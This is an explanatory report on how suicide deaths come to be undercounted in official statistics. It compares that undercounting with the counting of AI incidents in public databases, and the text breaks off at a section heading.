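# Under-reporting of stigmatised harms: what suicide statistics can and cannot teach about undercounted AI incidents

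## What is being counted, and how do events go missing from a count?

Suicide statistics count the deaths that a country's authorities have recorded as suicides. Governments use them to plan prevention and judge whether it works, and researchers use them to compare countries and decades. In most countries the figures are too low, partly because of shame, religious taboo, criminal law and officials' caution. *The reliability of suicide statistics* (Tøllefsen, Hem and Ekeberg, 2012) reviewed 31 checks of official figures, 16 of which found a shortfall of more than 10%.

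Counts of AI incidents are much newer than suicide statistics. An AI incident is, broadly, an event in which an AI system plays a part in a harm or near harm. The system's developer, the organisation that deploys it and the user may each have reasons to keep such an event quiet, as a bereaved family may with a suicide.

### From a death to a statistic

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) compiles the UK suicide total, and its methods guide, *Suicide rates in the UK QMI* (2025), explains how a death in England or Wales comes to be counted. Someone first has to find the death and see that it needs explaining. Police usually make the earliest judgement about intent. The forces that supply England's early-warning figures share a definition, printed in *Methodology*, the guide to that system. They provisionally label a death a "suspected suicide" if it was sudden and unexpected and their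 initial assessment points to a deliberate self-inflicted act or other signs of intentional self-harm.

An unexpected death then goes to a coroner, the official who investigates how the person died. According to *Coroners statistics 2025* (2026), coroners in England and Wales received reports of 147,800 deaths in 2025, or 26% of all registered deaths. For the other 74%, no coroner considered whether the person had meant to die.

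The coroner's inquest can take months or years, and ONS counts a death in the year it is registered, whenever it happened. Among suicides registered in 2017, the median delay between death and registration was 152 days in England. It was eight days in Scotland, where a public official, the Procurator Fiscal, investigates without an inquest. Mental Health Innovations, a British charity, notes that only 38.7% of the suicides registered in England and Wales in 2024 happened that year.

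At the end of the investigation, a certifier decides the cause and manner of death. The certifier may be a coroner, medical examiner, doctor or police officer, depending on the country. Cause means the disease or injury, and manner means the circumstances. Most American states offer five choices for manner: natural, accident, suicide, homicide and undetermined. Clark County, Ohio, advises certifiers to choose "undetermined" when the evidence for one manner is no more compelling than the evidence for another.

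The standard of proof is how sure the certifier must be. Until 26 July 2018, a coroner in England and Wales needed proof beyond reasonable doubt to record a suicide, the same standard as in a criminal trial. The standard then fell to the balance of probabilities (ONS, 2025). The coroner must now find it more likely than not that the person died from their own deliberate act and intended to die.

Next, ONS staff assign the coroner's conclusion a code from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the World Health Organization's list of causes of death. Suicides are coded X60 to X84, for intentional self-harm. Open conclusions, where the coroner could not decide between accident and intentional self-harm, are coded Y10 to Y34. Some coroners instead write a narrative conclusion, a factual account of the circumstances. If that account gives no indication of intent, the ICD rules require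 the coder to treat the injury as an accident. In 2011 coroners were advised to state the intention plainly in narrative conclusions, because possible suicides were being coded as accidents when they did not.

The national total then depends on which codes ONS adds together. It counts deaths from intentional self-harm from the age of 10 and deaths of undetermined intent from the age of 15. ONS assumes that deaths of undetermined intent were self-inflicted in adults and older teenagers, but not in younger children. A country that left out undetermined deaths would report a lower figure from the same death certificates.

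A suicide can go missing from the count in two ways. Under-reporting means the death never enters the count at all, while misclassification means it is counted under the wrong heading, such as accident. (Much of the literature, including the review by Tøllefsen and colleagues, uses "under-reporting" for both.) Some suicides are recorded as deaths of undetermined intent, the category for injury deaths in which officials could not decide between accident, suicide and homicide. Criminologists use the term "dark figure" for events that happened but never reached the official record.

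### What counts as an AI incident

The boundaries of an AI incident are less clear than those of a death, which is a single event with a date. The organisations that count AI incidents define them differently.

The Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, a public archive. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. To decide whether the system is implicated, an editor asks if the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. The editors do not rule on whether each allegation is true.

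The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, classes an event as an AI incident only if actual harm occurs. Under its definition, set out in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), the development, use or malfunction of an AI system must lead, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four results: injury or damage to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to one of these is an AI hazard.

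A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, and the two organisations treat it differently. If a robot starts to move dangerously and a worker cuts the power before anyone is hurt, the event is an incident under the database's rules but a hazard under the OECD's. If the robot's own safeguard had stopped it, Atherton and McGregor would usually not count a near harm. Wei and Heim (2025) include near misses among incidents in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, and observe that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025.

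It can also be unclear how many incidents one story contains. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) ask whether that is one incident or one for each family, and find no clear answer. Partly for such reasons, totals differ widely. In 2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, while the OECD's automated monitor of news stories held 9,218, along with 5,312 hazards.

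### Six filters between an event and a count

Whatever the definition, most events that meet it have to pass several filters before anyone can count them. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a funnel with six such filters.

| Filter | What has to happen | Illustration of a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm occurs in a form that someone could notice | A credit model marks down certain postcodes and nobody compares the results |
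| Attribution | Someone recognises it as a failure of an AI system | A rejected applicant assumes that a person made the decision |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and the record survives | A firm deletes its logs after 30 days |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | A firm settles with the victim on condition of silence |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | A local paper covers the case in a language the editors do not read |
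| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | An editor judges the event to be a hazard |

The biases at these stages, they write, "compound multiplicatively". That can be put as a formula. Let N be the true number of events, and let p₁ to p₆ be the chances of passing each filter, for an event that has passed the filters before it:

recorded count = N × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

If 1,000 events occur and each has a 0.7 chance of passing each of the six filters (an illustrative figure), 700 remain after detection, then 490, 343, 240, 168 and finally 118. The other 882 make up the dark figure, although each filter stopped only about three in ten of the events that reached it. A law that forced every firm to disclose everything would raise one of the six chances to 1 and increase the count from 118 to 168.

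Events also differ in their chance of being recorded. Mengesha and colleagues expect sudden, dramatic harms to vocal English-speaking victims to reach a database far more often than slow, diffuse harms to people with few resources. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 events have a 0.9 chance of passing each filter and the other 500 have a 0.5 chance. The average is still 0.7, but the database now holds about 274 events, 266 of them from the first group. Anyone who treated the database as a representative sample would conclude that the second kind of harm hardly ever happens. A harm that victims are ashamed of would be in the second group.

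### Events under the wrong heading

The funnel describes under-reporting. It fits deaths in England less well, because ONS works from a register that covers the whole population. A suicide missing from the English total is normally a death that someone did register, with a different conclusion. Misclassification also works in both directions, since a certifier can record an accident as a suicide, and it therefore needs a formula with two terms:

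recorded suicides = (true suicides × sensitivity) + (other deaths × (1 − specificity))

Sensitivity is the share of true suicides that certifiers record as suicides. Specificity is the share of other deaths that they record as something else. If 1,000 of 10,000 injury deaths are suicides, and certifiers have a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.99, they will record 800 of the true suicides and wrongly count 90 other deaths as suicides, for a total of 890.

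The total is 11% too low, but the records contain more errors than that figure suggests. Two hundred suicides are recorded under other headings, and about one in ten of the deaths recorded as suicides was not a suicide. If the specificity were 0.978, the total would be 998, which is almost exactly right, but a fifth of the deaths in it would not be suicides. Researchers who use the records to learn who dies by suicide need each death to be classified correctly, as well as an accurate total.

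The standard of proof affects both sensitivity and specificity. A coroner who needs proof beyond reasonable doubt will seldom call an accident a suicide, so specificity is high, but will record many true suicides as accidents or open cases. Lowering the standard raises sensitivity and may reduce specificity, and either change increases the recorded count.

AI incident databases can also contain wrong entries, since they accept allegations. Mengesha and colleagues still treat a database total as a lower bound on harm because so much goes unreported. That is reasonable for most kinds of harm today, as long as wrong entries remain fewer than missing ones.

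### False trends

A count that is too low shows the trend reliably only while the chance of an event being recorded stays the same. Suppose that 1,000 harmful events happen in each of two years, and that 12% are recorded in the first year and 18% in the second. The count rises from 120 to 180, which looks like a 50% increase in harm, though only the recording has changed. Small improvements in recording are enough to do this: if an event must pass six filters to be recorded, raising the chance of passing each one from 0.7 to 0.75 raises the recorded share from about 12% to about 18%.

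The error can also hide a real decline. If the true number had fallen by a third over the same two years, the count would have stayed at 120.

Suicide statisticians face this problem. ONS concluded that lowering the standard of proof in 2018 probably increased the number of deaths registered as suicide in England and Wales, but by too little to break the data series that begins in 1981. The early-warning figures from the police were disrupted more. *Near to real-time suspected suicide surveillance (nRTSSS) for England* (2026) covers about 60% of England's population from June 2025 onwards, down from about 80% before. That change would have cut the raw count by about a quarter even if the number of deaths had stayed the same. The statisticians publish rates for the population covered, and their checks suggest that losing those areas introduced no extra bias.

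That repair needs a denominator, which AI incidents rarely have. The denominator would be exposure, the number of people, uses or conversations in which a harm could have occurred. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count combines exposure with the frequency of harm per use and people's readiness to report. A rising count may reflect any of the three. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, warns that its counts depend on who publishes and do not estimate how often incidents happen. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says the events in the monitor are probably only a subset of those worldwide, and *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) lists the dependence of such databases on media coverage among its limitations.

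Under-reporting distorts a trend less than a total if the share of events recorded stays constant. If 12% of events are recorded in both years, a rise from 120 to 180 recorded events reflects a real rise of 50%, and the same holds for any other constant share. But stigma can weaken, legislators can change the penalties for an act or for hiding it, and a widely reported lawsuit can prompt other victims to come forward. Each of these would change the share of events recorded, perhaps without any change in the harm itself.

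Researchers have spent decades working out how shame, taboo, criminal law and official caution distort suicide statistics, and by how much. The question is whether the same mechanisms lower the count of AI incidents that developers, users or victims have reasons to hide, and where the comparison stops being useful.

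## How large is the undercount of suicide deaths?

No country has a complete list of its suicides, so researchers estimate the shortfall in official figures indirectly. In countries with good death registration, most recent estimates are below 20%. Elsewhere they range from about 20% to 90%. Part of that spread comes from differences in how well countries investigate deaths, and part from how researchers make the estimates.

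The size of the undercount depends partly on how it is calculated. In Dublin between 1964 and 1968, the official rate was 1.4 suicides per 100,000 people a year, but researchers who re-examined the coroners' records arrived at 5.3. Tøllefsen and colleagues divide the gap by the official rate, which gives an undercount of 279%. Dividing it by the corrected rate gives 74%, meaning that the official count missed 74 of every 100 suicides. The percentages below use the second method, except for the totals from the Tøllefsen review.

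### Reopening the files

The most direct method is for researchers to collect coroners', police and autopsy records, usually for accidents and undetermined deaths as well as suicides, and classify each death again. They have to assume that a reviewer can judge intent from these records better than the original certifier did.

*How many people die by suicide each year?* (Meda et al., 2025) reviews 42 studies covering 71 countries, two of them from the same coroner's office in South Yorkshire. For 1985 to 1991, one team counted 323 deaths with a suicide verdict and another 213 with open verdicts that it considered suicides, so the official verdicts left out 40% of the total. A second team, using similar criteria on cases from the 1990s, counted 295 suicides, of which 62 (21%) had received some other verdict. The coroner may have changed practice in between, or the second team may have been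 stricter, but the totals are not enough to tell which.

Reviewers' judgements also vary by country. When researchers in the 1970s gave the same 40 cases to Danish and English officials, the Danes consistently classed more of them as suicides.

Of the 31 studies in the review by Tøllefsen and colleagues, 23 relied on re-examination alone. Thirteen studies found the official figures fairly reliable or no more than 10% short, while 12 found a shortfall above 30% or called the statistics poor. Weaker studies tended to find larger errors. Five of the seven studies with the lowest quality scores were among those 12, but none of the three with the highest scores were. The reviewers thought there were too few studies to settle the point, and they found none from Africa.

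An easier method is to compare two registers. In Queensland, Australia, a specialist suicide register listed 2,728 suicides for 1990 to 1995, while the national statistics listed 2,585, or 5.2% fewer. This comparison finds only deaths that one office recorded as suicides and the other did not, so it misses any suicide that both recorded as an accident.

Comparisons of this kind also find deaths wrongly counted as suicides. In South Africa, researchers checked an injury surveillance system against full medico-legal investigations. The system had recorded 115 suicides, but eight of those deaths were not suicides and it had missed 14 that were, so the true number was 121. Meda and colleagues give the net undercount as 11.5%, but that figure counts only the 14 missed deaths. Once the eight wrongly included deaths are subtracted, the net undercount is 5%.

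The most careful test of this type covered 1,800 deaths of adults in Norway, Sweden and Denmark in 2008. For each country the researchers drew 200 recorded suicides, 200 accidents or undetermined deaths, and 200 natural deaths. Psychiatrists, forensic pathologists and a specialist in coding then classified them again. They confirmed 81% of the recorded suicides in the Swedish sample, 88% in the Norwegian and 90% in the Danish. Most of the others they moved to undetermined. They moved hardly any accidents or natural deaths the other way, and so ended up with slightly fewer suicides than the registers had. (That sum gives the three samples equal weight, however many deaths each category holds in the population.)

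These results partly reflect how little information the reviewers had. The Swedish sample came without autopsy reports. The Danish psychiatrist confirmed only 39% of its recorded suicides, while the coding specialist, who applied the ICD rules to the certificate, agreed with almost all of them. Two of the experts later reassessed some of the Swedish cases using autopsy and police reports. They removed very few deaths from the suicide category and reclassified 21% of the undetermined deaths as suicides. If that share held for all of Sweden's 300 to 400 undetermined deaths a year, the national suicide rate would rise from 12.7 to 13.4 per 100,000, an undercount of about 5%.

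### Adding the ambiguous deaths

Re-examination is slow, and many countries do not keep files good enough for it. A quicker method is to take the published totals and add the categories likely to include suicides, mainly deaths of undetermined intent. The ONS does this for adults in the UK. This assumes that every undetermined death was a suicide.

Counting all violent deaths of undetermined intent as suicides can produce very large corrections. A study of Malaysia in the 1980s did this and estimated a suicide rate of 8 to 13 per 100,000. The official rate was 1.5, which implies that at least 81% of suicides were missing from the official figures.

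Researchers who have re-examined undetermined deaths have usually found that most were not suicides. In France, a team reviewed 1998 death certificates from two regions and reclassified 35% of the undetermined deaths as suicides, along with 25% of the deaths from unknown causes. The Swedish figure for undetermined deaths was 21%. In countries with many unsolved violent deaths, most undetermined deaths may have other causes. *A method for reclassifying cause of death* compares three ways of dividing up 512,000 undetermined deaths. All three assign between 16% and 22% of them to suicide, and the rest to accidents and homicides.

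Counting every undetermined death as a suicide therefore overstates the number of suicides in that category. But the resulting total is not a safe upper limit, because it leaves out suicides recorded as accidents or natural deaths.

The French researchers' estimate raised recorded suicide in France by 21% among people aged 15 to 24 and by 23% among everyone under 65. They then applied the same shares to deaths of unknown cause or undetermined intent in 17 European countries. Only two countries changed places in the ranking. One was Portugal, whose rate rose from 6.6 to 25.3 per 100,000 because it had so many of these deaths. The correction assumed that a third of Portugal's undetermined deaths were suicides, which nobody had checked.

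### Comparing the people who died

A third method is to compare people in the ambiguous categories with people recorded as suicides, on characteristics such as age, sex and medical history. A nationwide Finnish study of 139 undetermined deaths from 1987 and 1988 drew on interviews with people who had known the deceased. The cases resembled suicides, and leaving them out appeared to lower the suicide rate by about 10%.

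Researchers in Utah used several statistical models to make the same comparison on a larger scale. They trained the models on poisoning deaths that certifiers had classed as accidents (1,485) or suicides (465), then applied them to 715 undetermined ones. The models classified 92% to 95% of the known cases correctly, and their results implied that the official count missed a third of poisoning suicides.

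However, the models treat the certifiers' existing decisions as correct. If some of the 1,485 accidents were really suicides, the models learned to repeat those mistakes. The method also assumes that people with similar histories died with similar intentions, but someone who dies in an accidental overdose may have the same history of illness as someone who dies by suicide.

There is also a bias in the other direction. Certifiers are more likely to recognise a suicide when the person had a record of mental illness. People who die by suicide without such a record, who in American data more often belong to ethnic minorities, may therefore be classed as undetermined deaths, and the lack of a record makes them look unlike the recorded suicides. One American study found that, other things being equal, certifiers were 40% more likely to class an ambiguous death as undetermined if the person was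 black than if the person was white.

### Correlating the rates

The last method compares death rates across places or over time and uses no individual records. If certifiers in some regions or decades put suicides under another heading, the suicide rate should be low when the rate under that heading is high, so researchers look for a negative correlation between the two.

The size of the undercount is sometimes clear. The eighth revision of the ICD, which countries adopted from 1968, introduced the category of undetermined intent. Björkenstam (2014) reports that recorded suicides then fell by 5% to 6% in the United States and Finland as certifiers moved deaths into the new category. A sudden rule change is good evidence because the actual number of suicides is unlikely to have fallen at the same moment.

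Ordinary variation in death rates is harder to interpret. Between 1984 and 1998, suicide and undetermined deaths moved in opposite directions in Belgium, Germany, Ireland and Spain, and in the same direction in Finland, Greece, the Netherlands and Sweden. Unemployment or heavy drinking could raise both rates at once and hide a shift of deaths from one category to the other. A study of Japan's 47 prefectures from 1995 to 2016 found no relationship between suicides and deaths of undetermined intent or unknown cause, and concluded that there was no strong evidence of an undercount. That conclusion assumes that any misclassification would vary between prefectures, because an error of the same size everywhere would produce no correlation.

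*Validity of suicide statistics in Europe in relation to undetermined deaths* (Värnik, Sisask and colleagues, 2011) uses undetermined deaths to test a country's suicide figures. A country passes if it has no more than 2 undetermined deaths per 100,000 people a year and if those deaths number no more than 20% of its suicides. These limits are rounded from the averages for the 15 western European states that belonged to the EU before 2004, which were 1.97 undetermined deaths and 10.15 suicides per 100,000. Twelve countries passed, including Norway, Greece, France and Ireland. The UK and Portugal failed, with undetermined deaths equal to 63% and 78% of suicides respectively.

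Failing the thresholds is a useful warning, but passing them proves less. France passed, although the French team had found enough hidden suicides in the 1998 records to raise the count by more than a fifth. This is partly because the team also looked at deaths of unknown cause, which the thresholds ignore. Norway's ratio was 1%, and its 2008 register contained no undetermined deaths. Norwegian doctors tended to record a doubtful case as a possible accident or a possible suicide instead. Värnik and colleagues warn that the thresholds cannot correct a suicide rate, since that would require looking at individual deaths.

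### Three countries

Estimates of the undercount in Canada, India and Indonesia vary widely and depend heavily on what the researchers compared. All the estimates below come from the review by Meda and colleagues.

| Country and period | Comparison | Share of suicides missing |
|---|---|---|
| Canada (Ontario), 2012 | Coroners' suicide findings against national death records | 1.2% |
| Canada, 1991–2001 | Recorded suicides against suicides plus undetermined deaths | 10% to 38% |
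| India, 2005–2015 | Police records against a statistical model | 37% |
| Indonesia, 2016–2021 | Police records against WHO estimates | 86% to 90% |

The Ontario study checked whether national records agreed with coroners' findings of suicide, and found few discrepancies. It could not detect suicides that coroners had classified as something else, which may be why the other Canadian estimate is so much higher.

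The Indian study compared police figures with estimates from the Global Burden of Disease study, a model of deaths by cause that covers nearly every country. Police records missed 21% to 31% of men's suicides and 47% to 54% of women's. The accuracy of those shares depends on the model, which also has to estimate the number of suicides in India from incomplete data.

Meda and colleagues write that Indonesia's undercount of 86% to 90% means almost one unreported suicide for each reported one. This is a slip, because that ratio would be an undercount of 50%. If 86.2% of suicides are unreported, 13.8 of every 100 are reported, so there are about six unreported suicides for each reported one. At 90.4%, there are about nine.

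### From 727,000 to one million

The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021. Meda and colleagues argue that the number is closer to one million. Theirs is the most ambitious attempt to quantify the global undercount, and readers can check most of the calculation.

They began with the 42 studies and excluded those that covered special groups, reported only correlations, used data from before about 1995 or could not support a national rate, which left 15. They also left out the Japanese study, which had found almost no undercount, and the other 14 gave an average undercount of 15.8%. They then removed three more: two with extreme results (1.2% in Ontario and 50.6% in a district in South India) and one that would have counted the United States twice. The remaining 11 gave an average of 17.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.9% to 28.1%.

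If 17.9% of suicides are missing, the 727,000 are the other 82.1%, and the true total is 727,000 ÷ 0.821, or about 885,000. That rate alone would not bring the total to a million.

The larger figure comes from splitting the countries by the quality of their death data, which WHO grades in four tiers. The undercount averaged 11.5% in studies from top-tier countries and 34.9% in studies from bottom-tier countries. The review's abstract presents these as rates for high-income and for low- and middle-income countries, but the bottom tier includes Taiwan, which is wealthy. The reviewers applied the lower rate to the 86 countries in the top two tiers and the higher rate to the 97 in the bottom two, although they had no studies from the third tier.

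| Countries | WHO estimate for 2021 | Undercount applied | Deaths added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 with better data | about 280,000 | 11.5% | 36,424 |
| 97 with poorer data | about 442,000 | 34.9% | 237,213 |

The additions bring the total to 1,000,638, with a range from 860,000 to 1.29 million. This implies a global undercount of 27%, well above the pooled average of 17.9%. The pooled average is lower because it gives each study roughly the same weight, and six of the 11 studies come from top-tier countries, while 61% of WHO's estimated suicides occur in the 97 countries with poorer data.

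Nearly nine-tenths of the extra deaths therefore depend on the 34.9% figure, which comes from four studies. They found undercounts of 30% in Taiwan, 37% in India, 18.8% in one district of Shanghai and 58.5% in one Kenyan county. An unweighted average of the four on the reviewers' scale (the logarithm of the odds) gives 34.9%, so the Kenyan county, where the study covered about 154,000 residents, counts for as much as India.

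The review's figures for Kenya are also inconsistent. It prints an undercount of 58.5%, but the 3,014 recorded and 2,838 missing suicides a year listed beside it work out to 48.5%. Its text reports a local rate of 14.6 per 100,000 against an official rate of 3.6, which would be an undercount of 75%. Repeating the calculation gives a world total of about 978,000 with 48.5%, about 1.05 million with 75%, and about 935,000 without the Kenyan study.

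Some of the top-tier rates are also shaky. The United States rate comes from an investigation of army deaths. The 7% used for Scandinavia comes from the study of 1,800 deaths, even though that study concluded that reclassification did not raise the official total. These choices matter when correcting a single country's figures, but they hardly affect the world total.

A dozen or so countries can represent the world only if undercounts are similar within each tier. The reviewers state this assumption and call for more evidence on it. Their results give reason to doubt it. Based on the 14 pooled studies, they would expect a new study's result to fall anywhere from 1.4% to 70.7%.

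The more serious difficulty is that they start from WHO's 727,000, an estimate already partly adjusted for under-recording, whereas the four studies measured how far *recorded* suicides fell short. According to WHO's *Suicide data*, only 86 countries have death registration good enough to use directly, and the figures for the other 97 come from models. Our World in Data's *How do global statistics on suicide differ between sources?* explains that even where registration is good, WHO reclassifies some deaths of undetermined intent as suicides, using shares from a 2006 study. Elsewhere, WHO relies mainly on the Global Burden of Disease model, which makes similar reclassifications and fills gaps with data from other places and years.

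The problem is clearest for India, where the 37% undercount is the gap between police records and the Global Burden of Disease estimate. WHO's figure for India already draws on the same model, so applying a further 34.9% would correct for much of the gap twice. Meda and colleagues excluded the Indonesian study from their average because it used WHO estimates as its benchmark, but they kept the Indian one.

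If the models had corrected the 97 countries perfectly, only the 36,424 deaths from the better-documented countries would need to be added, for a total of about 763,000. Even part of that addition would correct figures that had already been corrected. *Global, regional, and national burden of suicide, 1990–2021* (2025) gives the Global Burden of Disease study's total for 2021 as 746,000. That total offers little independent support for WHO's figure, since WHO uses the same model for most of the countries in doubt.

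A total of one million suicide deaths is still possible. The models depend on research from a few countries and periods, and they may correct too little in places where almost nobody investigates deaths. Researchers can test the models by interviewing families about how their relatives died and comparing the resulting suicide rate with the modelled one. The Indonesian researchers did this and found a lower rate than the model's.

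## How do stigma and taboo change the recorded cause of death?

In *The Social Meanings of Suicide* (1967), the sociologist Jack Douglas argued that official suicide rates measure how officials and families interpret deaths. Someone has to decide what the dead person intended, based on what relatives, doctors and police noticed and were willing to put on record. Two towns with different attitudes to suicide can therefore have different official rates even when the same share of residents take their own lives.

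Douglas was challenging a tradition that went back to Émile Durkheim, a founder of sociology, who in 1897 attributed the lower suicide rates of Catholic areas to the closer ties among Catholics. But a close community may also be better at keeping a suicide out of the record. *The Role of Medicolegal Systems in Producing Geographic Variation in Suicide Rates* (Klugman, Condran and Wray, 2013) makes the same point about American counties, where the social ties and prosperity that protect people from suicide may also help bereaved families press for a verdict of accident.

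The effect of stigma is hard to isolate because ordinary sources of error, such as a strict legal test for suicide or a shortage of pathologists, also lower the count, even where nobody is ashamed. Similarly, a developer that isn't hiding AI incidents may still undercount them because it never looked for them.

### What families hold back

Relatives often know more than anyone else about a person's last weeks. They may withhold information, describe the death as an accident or openly ask for a different verdict. Shame is one motive, and Meda and colleagues add the fear that a life insurer will refuse to pay.

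The sociologist Kruijt wrote in 1960 that Dutch Catholics would pretend ignorance, or tell the family doctor that a relative's suicide was an accident, to avoid a burial in unconsecrated ground. A Catholic doctor who knew what a finding of suicide would mean for the family might "turn a blind eye".

Van Poppel and Day (1996) tested this suspicion in *A Test of Durkheim's Theory of Suicide*, using Dutch records from 1905 to 1910, the only years in which the statistics office coded the religion of each person who died. Durkheim had compared whole districts, which risks an error called the ecological fallacy. A mostly Catholic province can have a low suicide rate even if its Catholics do not, because the rate also counts their non-Catholic neighbours.

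The age-adjusted recorded suicide rate among Catholics was 47% of the Protestant rate for men and 35% for women. But Catholics had higher rates of "sudden death" and of death from unknown or unspecified causes. Van Poppel and Day concluded that this excess accounted for the whole difference in suicide rates. They thought doctors and officials had used these vague categories for many Catholic deaths that would have been recorded as suicides among Protestants.

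The records do not show which of the vaguely described deaths were suicides. Catholics also had a 16% higher death rate from all causes, so they might have had more sudden deaths from illness. The accident figures also do not fit Kruijt's account very well. If relatives had often persuaded doctors that a suicide was an accident, Catholics should have had more recorded accidental deaths, but their total was lower than the Protestants'. Any concealed suicides seem to have been recorded under headings that did not require an explanation of what had happened.

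### Religion and national rates

The Qur'an condemns suicide, and few predominantly Islamic countries have traditionally reported it. Pritchard and Amanullah compared suicides and undetermined deaths in 17 of these countries with those in the UK (*An analysis of suicide and undetermined deaths in 17 predominantly Islamic countries*).

Meda and colleagues describe a later study in which Pritchard's group compared 21 predominantly Islamic countries with four strongly Catholic or Orthodox European countries. For each country, the group divided accidental and undetermined deaths by recorded suicides, and treated a ratio above 2 as a sign of under-reporting. Nineteen of the 21 Islamic countries exceeded that threshold, and almost half had a ratio of 15 or more. Sixteen reported fewer than 3 suicides per 100,000 people, about a third of the global average.

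A high ratio can also mean that suicide is rare. A country with 30 accidental deaths and 2 suicides per 100,000 has a ratio of 15 even if its officials have classified every death correctly. The threshold of 2 is low, too. *Autopsy rates and the misclassification of suicide and accident deaths* (Schmeckenbecher, Kapusta and colleagues, 2024) gives median rates of 17.9 accidental deaths and 9.0 suicides per 100,000 for European and North American countries in 2012 to 2022. If Pritchard's group defined accidents in a similar way, an ordinary Western country would be close to the threshold even without its undetermined deaths.

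Religion may also prevent some suicides. Van Poppel and Day cite an earlier comparison of 25 countries that linked commitment to certain religious beliefs with lower suicide rates among women but not men. *Religious Sanctions and Rates of Suicide Worldwide* also reports lower rates in countries with religious sanctions against suicide, most clearly among women. But those countries were also less likely to send WHO any figures, and the sanctions may have affected how officials recorded deaths. The suicides that officials misclassify are often women's, so a larger gap among women fits both prevention and misclassification.

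Pritchard's comparison of 20 Western countries for 2004 to 2006 avoids some of these problems by measuring undetermined deaths directly. Among people aged 75 or over, the rate was significantly higher in predominantly Catholic countries. But countries also differ in how they investigate the deaths of old people, whatever their religion.

### Who decides

American counties provide a test of whether local pressure affects certifiers. Some have an appointed medical examiner, who generally has medical or forensic training, while others have a coroner, who is usually elected and often has no medical qualification. Klugman and colleagues compared suicide rates in 2,788 counties from 1999 to 2002, allowing for poverty, divorce, household size, religion, gun ownership, region and other influences on suicide.

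| Official in charge | Women, suicides per 100,000 | Men, suicides per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical examiner | 5.26 | 27.66 |
| Elected coroner | 4.66 | 25.94 |

For an otherwise average county, the model predicts that elected coroners record about 11% fewer suicides among women and 6% fewer among men. The predicted rates for counties with appointed coroners are close to those for counties with medical examiners.

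Medical training does not seem to explain the difference. Even where elected coroners had to be physicians, recorded suicide rates were about 14% lower for women and 13% lower for men than under medical examiners. Appointed coroners, whether or not they had to be physicians, recorded about as many suicides as medical examiners. Klugman and colleagues therefore suspect that elected officials are more exposed to pressure from families and neighbours. However, only about 4% of the counties with elected coroners required them to be physicians, so the 14% and 13% figures rest on some 60 counties.

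Klugman and colleagues then looked for the missing suicides under other causes of death, with mixed results. In counties with elected coroners, women had 0.53 fewer suicides per 100,000 (leaving out firearm deaths) and 0.56 more deaths from illness. These figures are similar, but illness kills about 1,000 women per 100,000 a year, so a difference of 0.56 could easily be chance. Men in those counties had 13.8 fewer deaths from illness per 100,000. Elected coroners also recorded fewer undetermined deaths, a category that hidden suicides should have enlarged. The researchers accept that some unmeasured difference between the counties may be responsible, and say that they cannot prove under-reporting.

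The sociologist Stefan Timmermans, who observed medical examiners at work, expected the opposite result. He argued that wrongly declaring a suicide damages an examiner's authority more than wrongly failing to declare one, so examiners demand strong forensic evidence and set aside what they learn about the person's life. The county figures suggest that elected coroners are even more reluctant to declare suicides, but the figures cannot show how many suicides both kinds of official miss.

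Certifiers can also disagree without any pressure from a family, as Danish and English officials did over the same 40 files in the 1970s. But officials from Scotland and from England and Wales seemed to apply roughly the same criteria in an exchange of 264 case records from the same period, which Tøllefsen and colleagues list.

### How sure the certifier must be

The 2018 change to the standard of proof in England and Wales comes close to an experiment on certifiers' caution, since public attitudes are unlikely to have shifted at the same moment. ONS gives these rates for the two categories that make up its suicide total:

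| Deaths per 100,000 | 2010 | 2017 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional self-harm | 6.9 | 7.7 | 10.1 |
| Undetermined intent | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

Coroners now use the open category less, as we would expect if the old standard had stopped them from recording suicides they thought likely. But this trend began before the new rule. Intentional self-harm made up 69% of the ONS total in 2001, 81% in 2017 and about 89% from 2020 onwards.

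Moving deaths between undetermined and intentional self-harm does not change their combined total, but that total rose from about 9.5 to 11.4. The fall in undetermined deaths since 2017 can account for only about a fifth of the increase in intentional self-harm. The rest must have come from deaths that coroners would once have recorded under headings outside that total, such as accident, or from a real rise in suicide.

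The ONS statisticians looked for signs of both. Suicides in 2018 and 2019 exceeded the number their model predicted, and a separate test found some evidence of a step increase in 2018. But if coroners had been moving many deaths out of the accident category, recorded accidental deaths should have fallen. In the three accidental categories that ONS checked, average annual deaths rose by between 0.2% and 47% from 2013–2017 to 2019–2023. The largest increase was in accidental poisoning, where a rise in drug deaths could have hidden a transfer to suicide.

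Scotland's rate of probable suicide also rose in 2018 and 2019, although its standard did not change. ONS therefore calls the new standard a likely contributor among several. The new standard's starting date is also uncertain, because in late 2017 some coroners recommended applying it early, while others waited for the High Court ruling that introduced it.

Swinand (2024), in *The Potential Impact of Changes in Burden of Proof to Determine Suicide*, estimated a larger and more definite effect, with the new rule increasing deaths attributed to suicide by about 8% to 20%. Swinand compared the change in England and Wales with the change over the same period in Ireland, where the standard stayed the same, and assumed that the two trends would otherwise have been parallel. The estimate would probably have been smaller with Scotland as the comparison, since recorded suicide rose there without a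 new rule.

### How hard anyone looks

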